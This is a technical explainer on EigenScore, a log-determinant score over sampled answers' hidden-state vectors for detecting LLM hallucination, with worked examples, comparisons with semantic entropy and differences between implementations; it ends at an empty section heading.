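# The Log-Determinant of Answer Embeddings as a Hallucination Score (EigenScore)

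## Sampling several answers to detect hallucination

EigenScore is a score for detecting a large language model's hallucinations (wrong answers presented as fact). *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a second technique that alters the model's internal activations during generation. To compute EigenScore, one asks the model the same question several times, takes one internal vector (a list of numbers) for each answer, and measures how widely the vectors scatter. Wide scatter is a warning sign of hallucination. Several older detectors also compare repeated answers, by their wording or meaning, and EigenScore is best understood as a variation on them.

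### Random draws and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Two runs on the same question can draw different tokens at any step, and everything after that may differ.

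A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the usual rule, which divides each token's number $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which is how *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and the output stops varying.

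Most samplers also discard the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that this is needed because very improbable tokens occasionally come up and can make the text degenerate.

### Why wrong answers tend to vary

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

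A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them, so a model that saw the date once in training, or never, has little basis for telling it apart from the 364 wrong ones. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses this to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. Later training does not necessarily stop the model from guessing, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average than admitting uncertainty.

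The same lack of knowledge shows up in the token probabilities. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, contrast "Lionel Messi is a", where nearly all the probability may fall on "footballer", with "John Smith is a", where it may be spread over many professions. Repeated samples agree when the distribution is peaked and vary when it is flat. Every sampling detector depends on the self-consistency assumption that a model's sampled answers will be similar when it has the relevant knowledge and will diverge when it is making something up.

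There is decent evidence that a model's sampled answers tend to vary more in meaning when it is wrong. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The difference was smaller on CoQA, where the model can read a passage containing the answer, with averages of 1.77 and 1.27.

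Hallucinated answers don't always vary between draws, though. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, where a different random seed would have given a different answer. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training data may repeat it on every draw. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations on the question set SQuAD were identical in all ten draws, so comparing the texts cannot catch them.

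The sampling temperature determines how much the answers vary. Even a badly informed model repeats itself if the temperature is too low, but raising it too far makes correct answers vary as well. Kuhn and colleagues got their best detection at 0.5. Chen and colleagues also sampled at 0.5 and found that consistency methods perform worse above 1. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. They also drew one extra answer at 0.1 to estimate the model's best attempt, and used it to judge the model's accuracy.

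### Scoring the answers by probability and by wording

Perplexity takes the least compute of these scores because it needs only one answer. It measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, by averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities and exponentiating the result. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.40 and the perplexity is 1.49. Detection papers often report the average itself as "perplexity". In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in the software they used. Both versions rank answers in the same order of uncertainty.

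Length-normalised entropy extends this to several sampled answers by computing the same per-token average for each one and then averaging the results. Each additional token adds to an answer's total, so without dividing by length, long answers would look uncertain merely for being long.

Both scores can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than meaning. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which mean the same thing. Low token uncertainty also does not guarantee a correct answer. Wu and colleagues found that on competition mathematics problems that were easy for the model, correct solutions had visibly lower token entropy than incorrect ones. This pattern did not hold reliably on a problem that the model solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts.

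Lexical similarity ignores the probabilities and compares the words. For $K$ sampled answers $y^1, \dots, y^K$ it is the average overlap over all pairs:

$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}(y^i, y^j)$$

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, allowing gaps. Its usual form, the F-measure, is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. A low score means the answers agree less, so a detector treats it as a sign of possible hallucination.

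Word overlap can score answers as inconsistent when only their wording differs. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" three times, "It is Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. The average overlap over the 45 pairs is 0.27. If all six Canberra answers were the single word "Canberra", it would be 0.40. The model gives each city equally often in both cases, so rewording alone lowers the score by a third. Word overlap can also give contradictory answers a high score. "He was born in 1912" and "He was born in 1921" share four of their five words and score 0.8, though they disagree on the year, which is what matters here.

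### Semantic entropy and the entailment test

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, sorts the answers by meaning before it measures anything. In the simpler, discrete version, each group's probability is just its share of the sample. With $n_c$ of the $K$ answers in group $c$,

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{n_c}{K}$$

The ten Australian answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, so their entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. (Some papers, including Li and colleagues', use base 2, which would give 1.30 bits.) The score for ten answers ranges from 0, when they all share one meaning, to 2.30, when they all differ in meaning. Without the grouping, the five distinct strings would have given 1.50, so 0.60 of that came from differences in phrasing. The original version weights each group by the token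 probabilities of its answers instead of counting the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped, and grouping them requires a second model. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" is not a statement on its own and entails nothing until it is read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" The answers are processed in order. The first starts a group, and each later one joins an existing group if it and that group's representative entail each other, or starts a new group if there is no match. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a comparatively small model trained for entailment, and checked its decisions against 300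 hand-labelled generations. It was right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA.

A single misjudged pair of answers can split a group. Farquhar and colleagues give a case in which the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and to "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the other way round, so the answers were separated and a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

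A more basic problem, which a better entailment model would not fix, is that the grouping is all or nothing. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues observe in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it treats "apple" and "granny smith" as just as different as "apple" and "house". In the Australian example, the score would still be 0.90 if the three Sydney answers had instead said "somewhere in the Australian Capital Territory". Ideally it would be lower, because Canberra is in that territory.

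Grouping also doesn't help with errors that hardly vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" every time, though the right answer is 1. Two groups can give an entropy of at most 0.69, so these ten wrong answers would look safer than the ten answers in the Australian example, most of which are correct.

### Grading a detector

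Researchers test an uncertainty score on many questions whose answers they can mark as right or wrong, and report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.5 and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong answer is higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, researchers can use it to compare methods with different scales without choosing a threshold. Over the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tried, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed without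 grouping the answers.

Results like these depend a good deal on the task, and short factual questions are fairly favorable to such methods. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on three open models and four kinds of hallucination. On short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, every family of scores beat guessing on average. When the task was to stay faithful to a supplied document, the families were much closer to the chance level of 0.5.

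AUROC also presupposes that somebody has decided which answers are wrong, and with thousands of questions that somebody is a rule. The common ones are these:

- **ROUGE-L threshold.** The answer counts as right if its overlap with the reference answer exceeds a cut-off, which was 0.3 for Kuhn and colleagues and 0.5 for Chen and colleagues.
- **Embedding similarity.** A separate model turns both texts into vectors, and the answer counts as right if the cosine of the angle between them is large enough. Chen and colleagues required more than 0.9.
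- **Exact match.** The answer must equal the reference after minor clean-up. Li and colleagues begin with this and give answers that fail it a second chance through an entailment test.
- **LLM judge.** A language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the two mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 in this role, because word overlap breaks down when a full sentence meets a one-word reference.

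The choice of label can change how well a detector appears to do. Against the reference "Canberra", the answer "The capital is Canberra" has a ROUGE-L of 0.40, so it counts as correct under the 0.3 rule and as a hallucination under the 0.5 rule. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination under both.

### From text to vectors

All the sampling scores so far use the finished text or the token probabilities. A score can also use the model's hidden states. A language model is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each token enters the stack as a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and each layer recomputes that vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A layer's output vector for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's hidden state.

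The hidden state of an answer's last token plausibly reflects the answer's meaning, because it can draw on the question and the rest of the answer. Chen and colleagues also argue that turning hidden states into words loses information. Some evidence suggests that hidden states carry information about whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell, as described by Manakul and colleagues, trained a classifier to predict this from hidden states. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a simple classifier of this sort reached an average AUROC of 0.687, well above guessing, although it did worse on kinds of question that it had not seen in training. Such classifiers also need labelled examples, unlike the sampling scores.

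Detection depends on which layer and token the vector comes from. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, Chen and colleagues got clearly better detection from layers near the middle than from the first or last ones, and the last token's vector did better than an average over all the answer's tokens. Better detection does not establish that the distance between two such vectors depends on meaning alone. A hidden state also reflects its token and the wording that came before, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" will not have exactly the same vector.

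EigenScore assumes that answers with the same meaning have vectors that are close enough together. It takes one vector per sampled answer, by default the last token's hidden state in a middle layer, and measures the spread of these vectors with the logarithm of a determinant. This requires no entailment model to check whether two answers agree. It also doesn't require sorting answers into separate groups, since two vectors can be any distance apart.

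## How the score is computed from ten answers

With Chen and colleagues' default settings, the model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.5, with a top-k of 5 and a top-p of 0.99. It picks each token from at most five candidates, so short answers are often identical.

The ten answers are used only to compute the score, and the answer graded as right or wrong may not be among them. When LLaMA-7B was asked to name the second book in the "Alchemyst" series, its graded answer was "the alchemyst: the secret of the immortal Nicholas flamel", which matches none of the ten samples. EigenScore therefore measures the model's uncertainty about a question and can't be used to distinguish good answers to that question from bad ones.

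### From ten vectors to a table of inner products

Each answer contributes one vector, the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. For a model with $L$ layers, the layer index is $L/2$, rounded down, so LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, uses layer 16. Its hidden states have 4,096 entries, so every answer becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, regardless of its length.

The method next centres each vector by subtracting the mean of its own entries. For example, (3, 1, 2) has a mean of 2 and becomes (1, −1, 0). The method then computes the inner product of every pair of vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length. For two different vectors, the inner product is large if both are long and point in similar directions, and zero if they are perpendicular. These inner products form a table with ten rows and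 ten columns, called the Gram matrix.

With the ten vectors as the columns of $Z$, and $d$ as the number of entries in each, Chen and colleagues write the table as

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad J_d = I_d - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}_d\mathbf{1}_d^\top$$

Here $I_d$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}_d$ is a column of $d$ ones. Multiplying by $J_d$ does the centring.

The paper calls $\Sigma$ a "covariance matrix", but "Gram matrix" is clearer, because $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix only in an unusual sense, with the ten answers as variables and the 4,096 entries of each vector as observations. $J_d$ subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries, so what the ten answers have in common still affects $\Sigma$. Measuring how far the answers scatter around their average would instead require subtracting the mean of the ten vectors from each one, which would reduce ten identical vectors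 to zero.

The score is based on the determinant of this table, a single number that the next part explains. If two of the ten vectors are identical, the determinant is zero and has no logarithm. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant, $\alpha = 0.001$, to each of the ten entries on the table's diagonal. EigenScore is the logarithm of the resulting determinant, divided by the number of answers $K$:

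$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the eigenvalues of the table after the addition. The determinant is the product of these eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The score is the average of those logarithms.

### What the determinant and the eigenvalues measure

Two vectors of length 1 form two sides of a parallelogram whose area is the sine of the angle $\theta$ between them. Their Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and $\cos\theta$ off the diagonal, so its determinant is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, the square of the area.

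The same holds with more vectors. *Semantic Volume* (2025), which applies a closely related score to ambiguous questions as well as to answers, describes the case of three vectors, where the square root of the determinant is the volume of the slanted box with those vectors as its edges. Ten vectors span a ten-dimensional box. If one vector repeats another or is a weighted sum of the others, the box is flat and its volume is zero.

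The squared volume is the product of the eigenvalues, one for each of several perpendicular directions. The first direction is the one along which the vectors' squared components have the greatest sum, and that sum is the largest eigenvalue. The second eigenvalue is the greatest such sum among directions perpendicular to the first direction, and so on.

For example, two unit vectors 60° apart each lie 30° from the line midway between them. Their components along that line are both 0.87, and the squares add up to 1.5. Their components perpendicular to it are both 0.5 in size, and the squares add up to 0.5. These sums are the eigenvalues, and their product, 0.75, is the squared area of the parallelogram the vectors form.

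Adding α to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by exactly α. For two unit vectors, with α at 0.001 and logarithms to base 10, the score depends on the angle like this:

| Angle | Eigenvalues before adding α | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| 10° | 1.985 and 0.015 | 0.17 | −0.75 |
| 0° | 2 and 0 | 0 | −1.35 |

The eigenvalues add up to 2 in every row because their sum equals the sum of the squared lengths. The angle changes only how evenly the two directions share that total. The score hardly moves between 90° and 60°, but it drops by 0.60 between 10° and 0°. The same change in an eigenvalue shifts its logarithm more when the eigenvalue is small, so the smallest eigenvalues have the most influence on the score.

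EigenScore also depends on the lengths of the vectors, because it does not scale them to length 1 before taking the determinant, as *Semantic Volume* does. Doubling the length of all ten vectors multiplies the eigenvalues by four before α is added. If the vectors point in ten clearly different directions, this raises the score by 0.60 in base 10. If they are identical, only one eigenvalue grows and the score rises by 0.06. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, mentions variants that replace the inner products with cosine similarities, which also removes the effect of length.

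### Two published cases recomputed

Chen and colleagues print the sampled answers, the eigenvalues and the final score for some of the questions LLaMA-7B answered from Natural Questions, a factual question dataset, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

When asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" all ten times. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Only the choice of tokens is random, so identical answers to the same question produce identical hidden states. The ten vectors are therefore the same, and all 100 entries of the Gram matrix are equal. The printed eigenvalues imply that each entry is 0.523. A ten-by-ten matrix with equal entries has one eigenvalue equal to the sum of a row, here ten times 0.523, and nine equal to zero. Adding α to each gives the printed list, which has one eigenvalue of 5.235 and nine of 0.001.

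The base-10 logarithm of 5.235 is 0.72, and that of 0.001 is −3. The score is

$$\frac{0.72 + 9 \times (-3)}{10} = -2.63$$

which is the figure in the paper. Natural logarithms would have given −6.05.

Another question asks where the body best absorbs iron ("fe" in the original wording). The samples were "in the liver" twice, "small intestine" twice, "the small intestine" twice, and "in the intestines", "in the small intestine", "fat" and "fatty tissues" once each. That makes seven different strings, and seven of the ten eigenvalues are above 0.001:

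| Eigenvalue | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|
| 3.716 | 0.570 |
| 0.434 | −0.362 |
| 0.378 | −0.423 |
| 0.175 | −0.756 |
| 0.099 | −1.003 |
| 0.042 | −1.376 |
| 0.025 | −1.603 |
| 0.001 (three times) | −3 each |

The logarithms add up to −13.95, and dividing by ten gives −1.40, which again matches the printed score. The paper's formula has "log" without a stated base, but both printed scores require base 10. Natural logarithms would have given −3.21 here.

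The eigenvalues add up to 5.24 for the Stanley Cup question and 4.87 for the iron question, so the vectors are about equally long on average. For the Stanley Cup, nearly all of the total falls in one direction, while for iron about a quarter of it falls in others. The score is the average of the eigenvalues' logarithms, which equals the logarithm of their geometric mean. That mean is 0.0024 for the Stanley Cup and 0.040 for iron, about 17 times as large.

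If the ten Stanley Cup vectors kept their lengths but were all perpendicular to each other, all ten eigenvalues would be 0.524 and the score would be −0.28. Real answers to one question score well below that. The highest score among the printed cases is −1.05, for a question about where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends. LLaMA-7B's ten replies include only one exact repeat and name several combinations of places.

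### Turning the score into a decision

A score of −1.40 says nothing about whether to distrust an answer until someone sets a threshold. In the case study, Chen and colleagues treat an EigenScore above −1.74 as a sign of hallucination. They chose the value that maximises the G-Mean:

$$\text{G-Mean} = \sqrt{TPR \times (1 - FPR)}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of hallucinations that the threshold catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct answers that it flags. A threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 30% of correct answers has a G-Mean of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} = 0.75$. Lowering the threshold until it catches 95% of hallucinations but flags 60% of correct answers reduces the G-Mean to 0.62. A detector that flags everything or nothing has a G-Mean of zero.

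The score needs no training, but choosing a threshold this way requires answers already labelled right or wrong. The G-Mean gives equal weight to the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers left unflagged, which will not suit every use. Someone screening medical answers might accept many more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

By this threshold, the iron question counts as a detected hallucination and the Stanley Cup question as a missed one, since repeating a single wrong answer keeps the score low. The iron question counts as a detection partly because its label is strict. LLaMA-7B's graded answer was "in the small intestine" and the reference is "in the duodenum", which is the first part of the small intestine. The ROUGE-L rule with a cut-off of 0.5 would have marked the answer correct, because the shared words "in the" give an overlap of 0.57.

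Other scores fall close to the threshold. LLaMA-7B answered "the hand" when asked which body part takes up most of the primary motor cortex. The reference answer is "face", and the score was −1.69. The model correctly named Joseph Nye Welch as the person who said "have you no sense of decency", and that score was −1.85. The threshold classifies both answers correctly, but their scores differ by only 0.16. A single eigenvalue rising from 0.001 to 0.04 would change the score by that much.

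### Choosing the layer and the token

The evidence for taking the vector from the middle of the network is an ablation (an experiment that varies one design choice at a time) by Chen and colleagues, in which LLaMA-7B's middle layers did better than the first and last ones on CoQA. The caption of their chart gives the default as layer 17, although half of the model's 32 layers is 16. Both numbers can be right if the software numbers the hidden states from zero and puts the input embeddings first, which makes number 16 the seventeenth item.

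A plausible explanation for the last layers' poor result is that the model computes its next-token probabilities from the top layer, so vectors there have more to do with the next token than with the answer as a whole. The ablation does not test this explanation, and it covers one model and one dataset, so the best layer could well be different for others.

The last token's advantage over an average of all the tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison also changes the layer. According to the caption, the last-token line uses the middle layer, while the average line uses the last layer, which was already a poor choice. A fair comparison would have taken the average from the middle layer too.

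### Differences between implementations

Other researchers' implementations of EigenScore vary. The baseline in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) keeps the last token and the middle layer but omits feature clipping, the original method's second technique, which limits extreme activations.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, part of a library of uncertainty scores for language models, also takes the last token's vector from the middle layer. It centres the vectors as in the formula, multiplies them together and adds 0.001 to the diagonal of the resulting matrix. As a safeguard, it replaces any eigenvalue that is not positive with a tiny positive number, then averages the natural logarithms of the eigenvalues.

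*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under shared conditions, computes EigenScore with base-10 logarithms and the same α, but from a different vector. It averages the hidden states over the answer's saved tokens and by default uses the last available layer. When that is the model's final layer, this combination is the one that did worse in the original ablation. A weak EigenScore result in that benchmark would therefore be weaker evidence against the original version than against this one.

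| | Chen and colleagues | LM-Polygraph | Li, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | last token | last token | average over saved tokens |
| Default layer | middle | middle | last available |
| Logarithm | base 10, judging by the printed scores | natural | base 10 |
| α | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Switching from base 10 to natural logarithms multiplies every score by 2.303. This doesn't change the order of the questions or the AUROC, but the threshold has to be scaled too, from −1.74 to −4.01.

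The matrix itself may also differ, which would be more serious. Because a covariance is an average, standard software divides the sum of products by the number of observations, here about 4,096, or by one less. The formula in the original paper omits this division, and LM-Polygraph follows the formula, but the program behind the published scores would have divided if it used a standard covariance routine.

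The printed eigenvalues fit either reading. In the Stanley Cup case, each entry of the table is 0.523. If the computation doesn't divide by the number of entries in the vector, 0.523 is the squared length of a vector with 4,096 entries, and a typical entry is about 0.011 in size. If it does divide, 0.523 is the average squared entry, and a typical entry is about 0.72. Checking one middle-layer hidden state from LLaMA-7B would show which reading is right.

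If the published version does divide, α is about 4,096 times smaller relative to the data in LM-Polygraph, although both programs set it to 0.001. The two cases from before would then come out very differently:

| Calculation | Stanley Cup | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| Published score (base 10) | −2.63 | −1.40 |
| Natural logarithms, same matrix | −6.05 | −3.21 |
| Natural logarithms, matrix 4,096 times larger | −5.22 | 2.60 |

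Converting the threshold to natural logarithms would not fix this. With the larger matrix, the "sense of decency" question would score −0.11, far above the converted threshold of −4.01, so the detector would flag a correct answer that the published threshold does not flag.

Scaling the matrix can even change which of two questions looks more uncertain. Multiplying it by 4,096 raises every eigenvalue well above α by about that factor, but an eigenvalue that comes entirely from α stays at 0.001, so a question with more distinct answers gains more. Suppose question A's answers are three distinct strings with very different vectors, and the eigenvalues before adding α are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, with the rest zero. Question B has four distinct strings with nearly identical vectors, and its nonzero eigenvalues are 4.97 and three of 0.01. In base 10, A scores −2.10 and B scores −2.32, so A looks more uncertain.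 With the matrix 4,096 times larger, A scores −1.02 and B scores −0.89, so B does. The two programs could therefore report different AUROCs for the same answers, and anyone switching between them would have to rescale α as well as choose a new threshold.

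## What raises the score: repeated strings, rewordings and different answers

EigenScore depends mainly on how many of the ten answers are different strings, and less on the distance between the strings' vectors. A change of capitalisation can raise the score nearly as much as a change of meaning.

### Why exact repeats keep the score low

Suppose the $K$ answers contain only $m$ different strings, and so only $m$ different vectors. These span at most $m$ perpendicular directions, which means that at most $m$ eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are above zero. Adding α turns each of the other $K - m$ into α. The score is therefore

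$$E = \frac{1}{K}\left[(K-m)\log\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i\right]$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ are the remaining eigenvalues with α included. With the default α of 0.001 and base-10 logarithms, each repeat contributes −3 to the sum, which is −0.3 to the average of ten. A new string replaces one of those −3s with the logarithm of a larger number.

Chen and colleagues don't give this derivation, but their appendix makes it possible to check it. They print 19 different lists of ten answers together with the eigenvalues, and in 18 of them the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of distinct strings. These are some of them:

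| Question | Distinct strings | Eigenvalues above 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | 1 | −2.63 |
| A good used in place of another | 2 | 2 | −2.40 |
| Whom the US won independence from | 3 | 3 | −2.23 |
| "Have you no sense of decency" | 5 | 5 | −1.85 |
| End of the Latin Mass | 6 | 6 | −1.59 |
| Where the body absorbs iron | 7 | 7 | −1.40 |
| Highway of Heroes | 9 | 9 | −1.05 |

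The score rises by 1.58 from one distinct string to nine, or about 0.20 per extra string. It also varies among questions with the same number of distinct strings, from −1.62 to −1.41 for the four questions with six.

The exception is a list of answers about wine-producing states that LLaMA-7B generated with feature clipping on. It contains "california" five times, "new york" twice, and "Washington", "washington" and "michigan" once each. These are five distinct strings, but nine eigenvalues are above 0.001, so at least nine of the ten hidden-state vectors must have differed, including some for answers that look identical in print. One possible reason is that the text was trimmed before printing, because the answers to the same question without clipping all end in a comma and these do not. Another is that the clipping limits, which the method updates as the model runs, changed between answers.

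### How many strings a flag requires

The rank argument has an awkward consequence for the detection threshold of −1.74. The vectors' total squared length, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues before adding α, is at most 5.42 in the printed cases. For a given total, the product of $m$ eigenvalues is greatest when they are all equal. With four distinct strings, each would then be about 1.36, and the score would be

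$$\frac{4 \times 0.13 + 6 \times (-3)}{10} = -1.75$$

Four distinct strings can't push the score over the threshold unless the vectors are longer than in any printed case. A model could therefore name four different people about equally often, and the score still wouldn't flag its answer as a hallucination.

Flagging every question with five or more distinct strings gives the same decision as the EigenScore threshold on 18 of the 19 lists. The exception is the "sense of decency" question, which has five distinct strings but scores −1.85. These lists were chosen to illustrate the method, so the agreement might well be lower on a full dataset.

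It would also be lower for long answers. Ten sampled paragraphs are usually ten different strings, so the count would be ten for nearly every question. Without repeated strings, no eigenvalue would come entirely from α, so the score would depend on the distances between vectors.

### A capital letter and a different singer

When a list contains just two strings, one can work back from the eigenvalues to the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let the strings occur $a$ and $b$ times, and assume that both vectors have the same squared length $s$. The two nonzero eigenvalues, before adding α, satisfy

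$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = (a+b)\,s, \qquad \lambda_1\lambda_2 = ab\,s^2(1-c^2)$$

where $c$ is the cosine. Without clipping, LLaMA-7B answered the wine question with "California," eight times and "california," twice. The eigenvalues are 5.306 and 0.112, so $s$ is 0.542 and the product is 0.595. Solving for the cosine gives 0.93. The same calculation works for the other two lists with two strings:

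| Strings | Times each occurs | Cosine | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "California," and "california," | 8 and 2 | 0.93 | −2.42 |
| "substitute" and "a substitute" | 7 and 3 | 0.92 | −2.40 |
| "freddie mercury" and "claire torry" | 9 and 1 | 0.55 | −2.38 |

The last row, after clipping, is from a question about who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky"; the right answer is Clare Torry. The cosines suggest that hidden states reflect meaning to some extent, because the two singers' vectors are much further apart than those for the two spellings of California. But the scores hardly reflect this difference. Ten identical answers would have scored −2.63 in either case, so two lower-case letters raised the score by about 0.20, and one answer naming a different person raised it by 0.25.

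There is a limit to what one answer can add. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, propose a related score for models that also handle images, audio and video. They prove that if all vectors have length 1, replacing one of $k$ answers changes the log-determinant part of their score by at most $\log((1+\epsilon)/\epsilon)/2k$, where $\epsilon$ is their counterpart of α. EigenScore divides by $K$ instead of $2K$ and doesn't fix the lengths, so for vectors of squared length $s$ the limit becomes

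$$\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{s+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $s$ at 0.5 and ten answers, the maximum is 0.27. Clare Torry's name came close to it. By the two-string formula, a single "california," among nine "California," would have added 0.18, two-thirds of the maximum, so a difference in meaning could add little more.

The proportions of the answers also make little difference, since they enter the formula only through the product $ab$. With ten answers, going from a nine-to-one split to an even one raises $ab$ from 9 to 25, which adds only 0.04 to EigenScore, about a quarter of what the one lower-case letter would add. EigenScore therefore barely distinguishes a model that splits evenly between two answers from one that gives a stray answer once in ten draws, though these are very different situations. Semantic entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats over the same change if the two strings differ in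 meaning.

### How α sets the weight of a rewording

The role of α is clearer in a smaller example with two answers, whose vectors each have a squared length of 0.5. Suppose the cosine $c$ between them is 1 if the second answer repeats the first, 0.95 if it rewords it and 0.6 if it means something else. These values are assumed, but they are close to the ones above. The eigenvalues are $0.5(1+c)+\alpha$ and $0.5(1-c)+\alpha$. For the rewording, with α at 0.001, they are 0.976 and 0.026. Their base-10 logarithms are −0.01 and −1.59, so the score, which is the mean of the two, is −0.80.

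| Second answer | Cosine | Score with α = 0.001 | Score with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1 | −1.50 | −0.48 |
| Rewording | 0.95 | −0.80 | −0.44 |
| Different meaning | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.28 |

With α at 0.001, replacing a repeated answer with a rewording raises the score by 0.70, and replacing the rewording with an answer that has a different meaning adds another 0.40. With α at 0.1, the two increases are 0.04 and 0.15, so the change of meaning has the larger effect. The two increases are equal when α is about 0.005.

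This happens because α is added to each eigenvalue. A rewording raises the smaller eigenvalue from zero to 0.025. With α included, that is a 26-fold increase when α is 0.001, but only a 1.25-fold increase when α is 0.1. As α approaches zero, the gap in score between a repeat and any rewording, however slight, grows without limit, while the gap between a rewording and a different answer approaches about 0.41.

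This makes the unresolved question about scaling more important. If LM-Polygraph's α is in effect 4,096 times smaller than the original, then changing the second answer in the two-answer example from an exact repeat to a rewording would raise the base-10 score by 2.50. That is six times as much as changing it from a rewording to an answer with a different meaning.

Because α only shifts the eigenvalues, the published cases can be recalculated with a different α. With α = 0.1, the lower-case "california," answers raise the score by 0.03 instead of 0.20, and Clare Torry's name raises it by 0.06 instead of 0.25. The different name then raises the score about twice as much as the different spelling.

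A larger α is only a partial remedy, because it also hides small differences between vectors that reflect real differences in meaning. When asked how many seasons the television series *Rules of Engagement* has, LLaMA-7B answered 3, 4, 6, 7 and 11 across draws, in seven distinct strings. Two of the seven eigenvalues are only 0.011 and 0.004, and an α of 0.1 would swamp them. Chen and colleagues don't vary α in their published ablations, so it is unclear whether 0.001 is a good compromise or just a conventional small number.

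### Whether hidden states bring rewordings together

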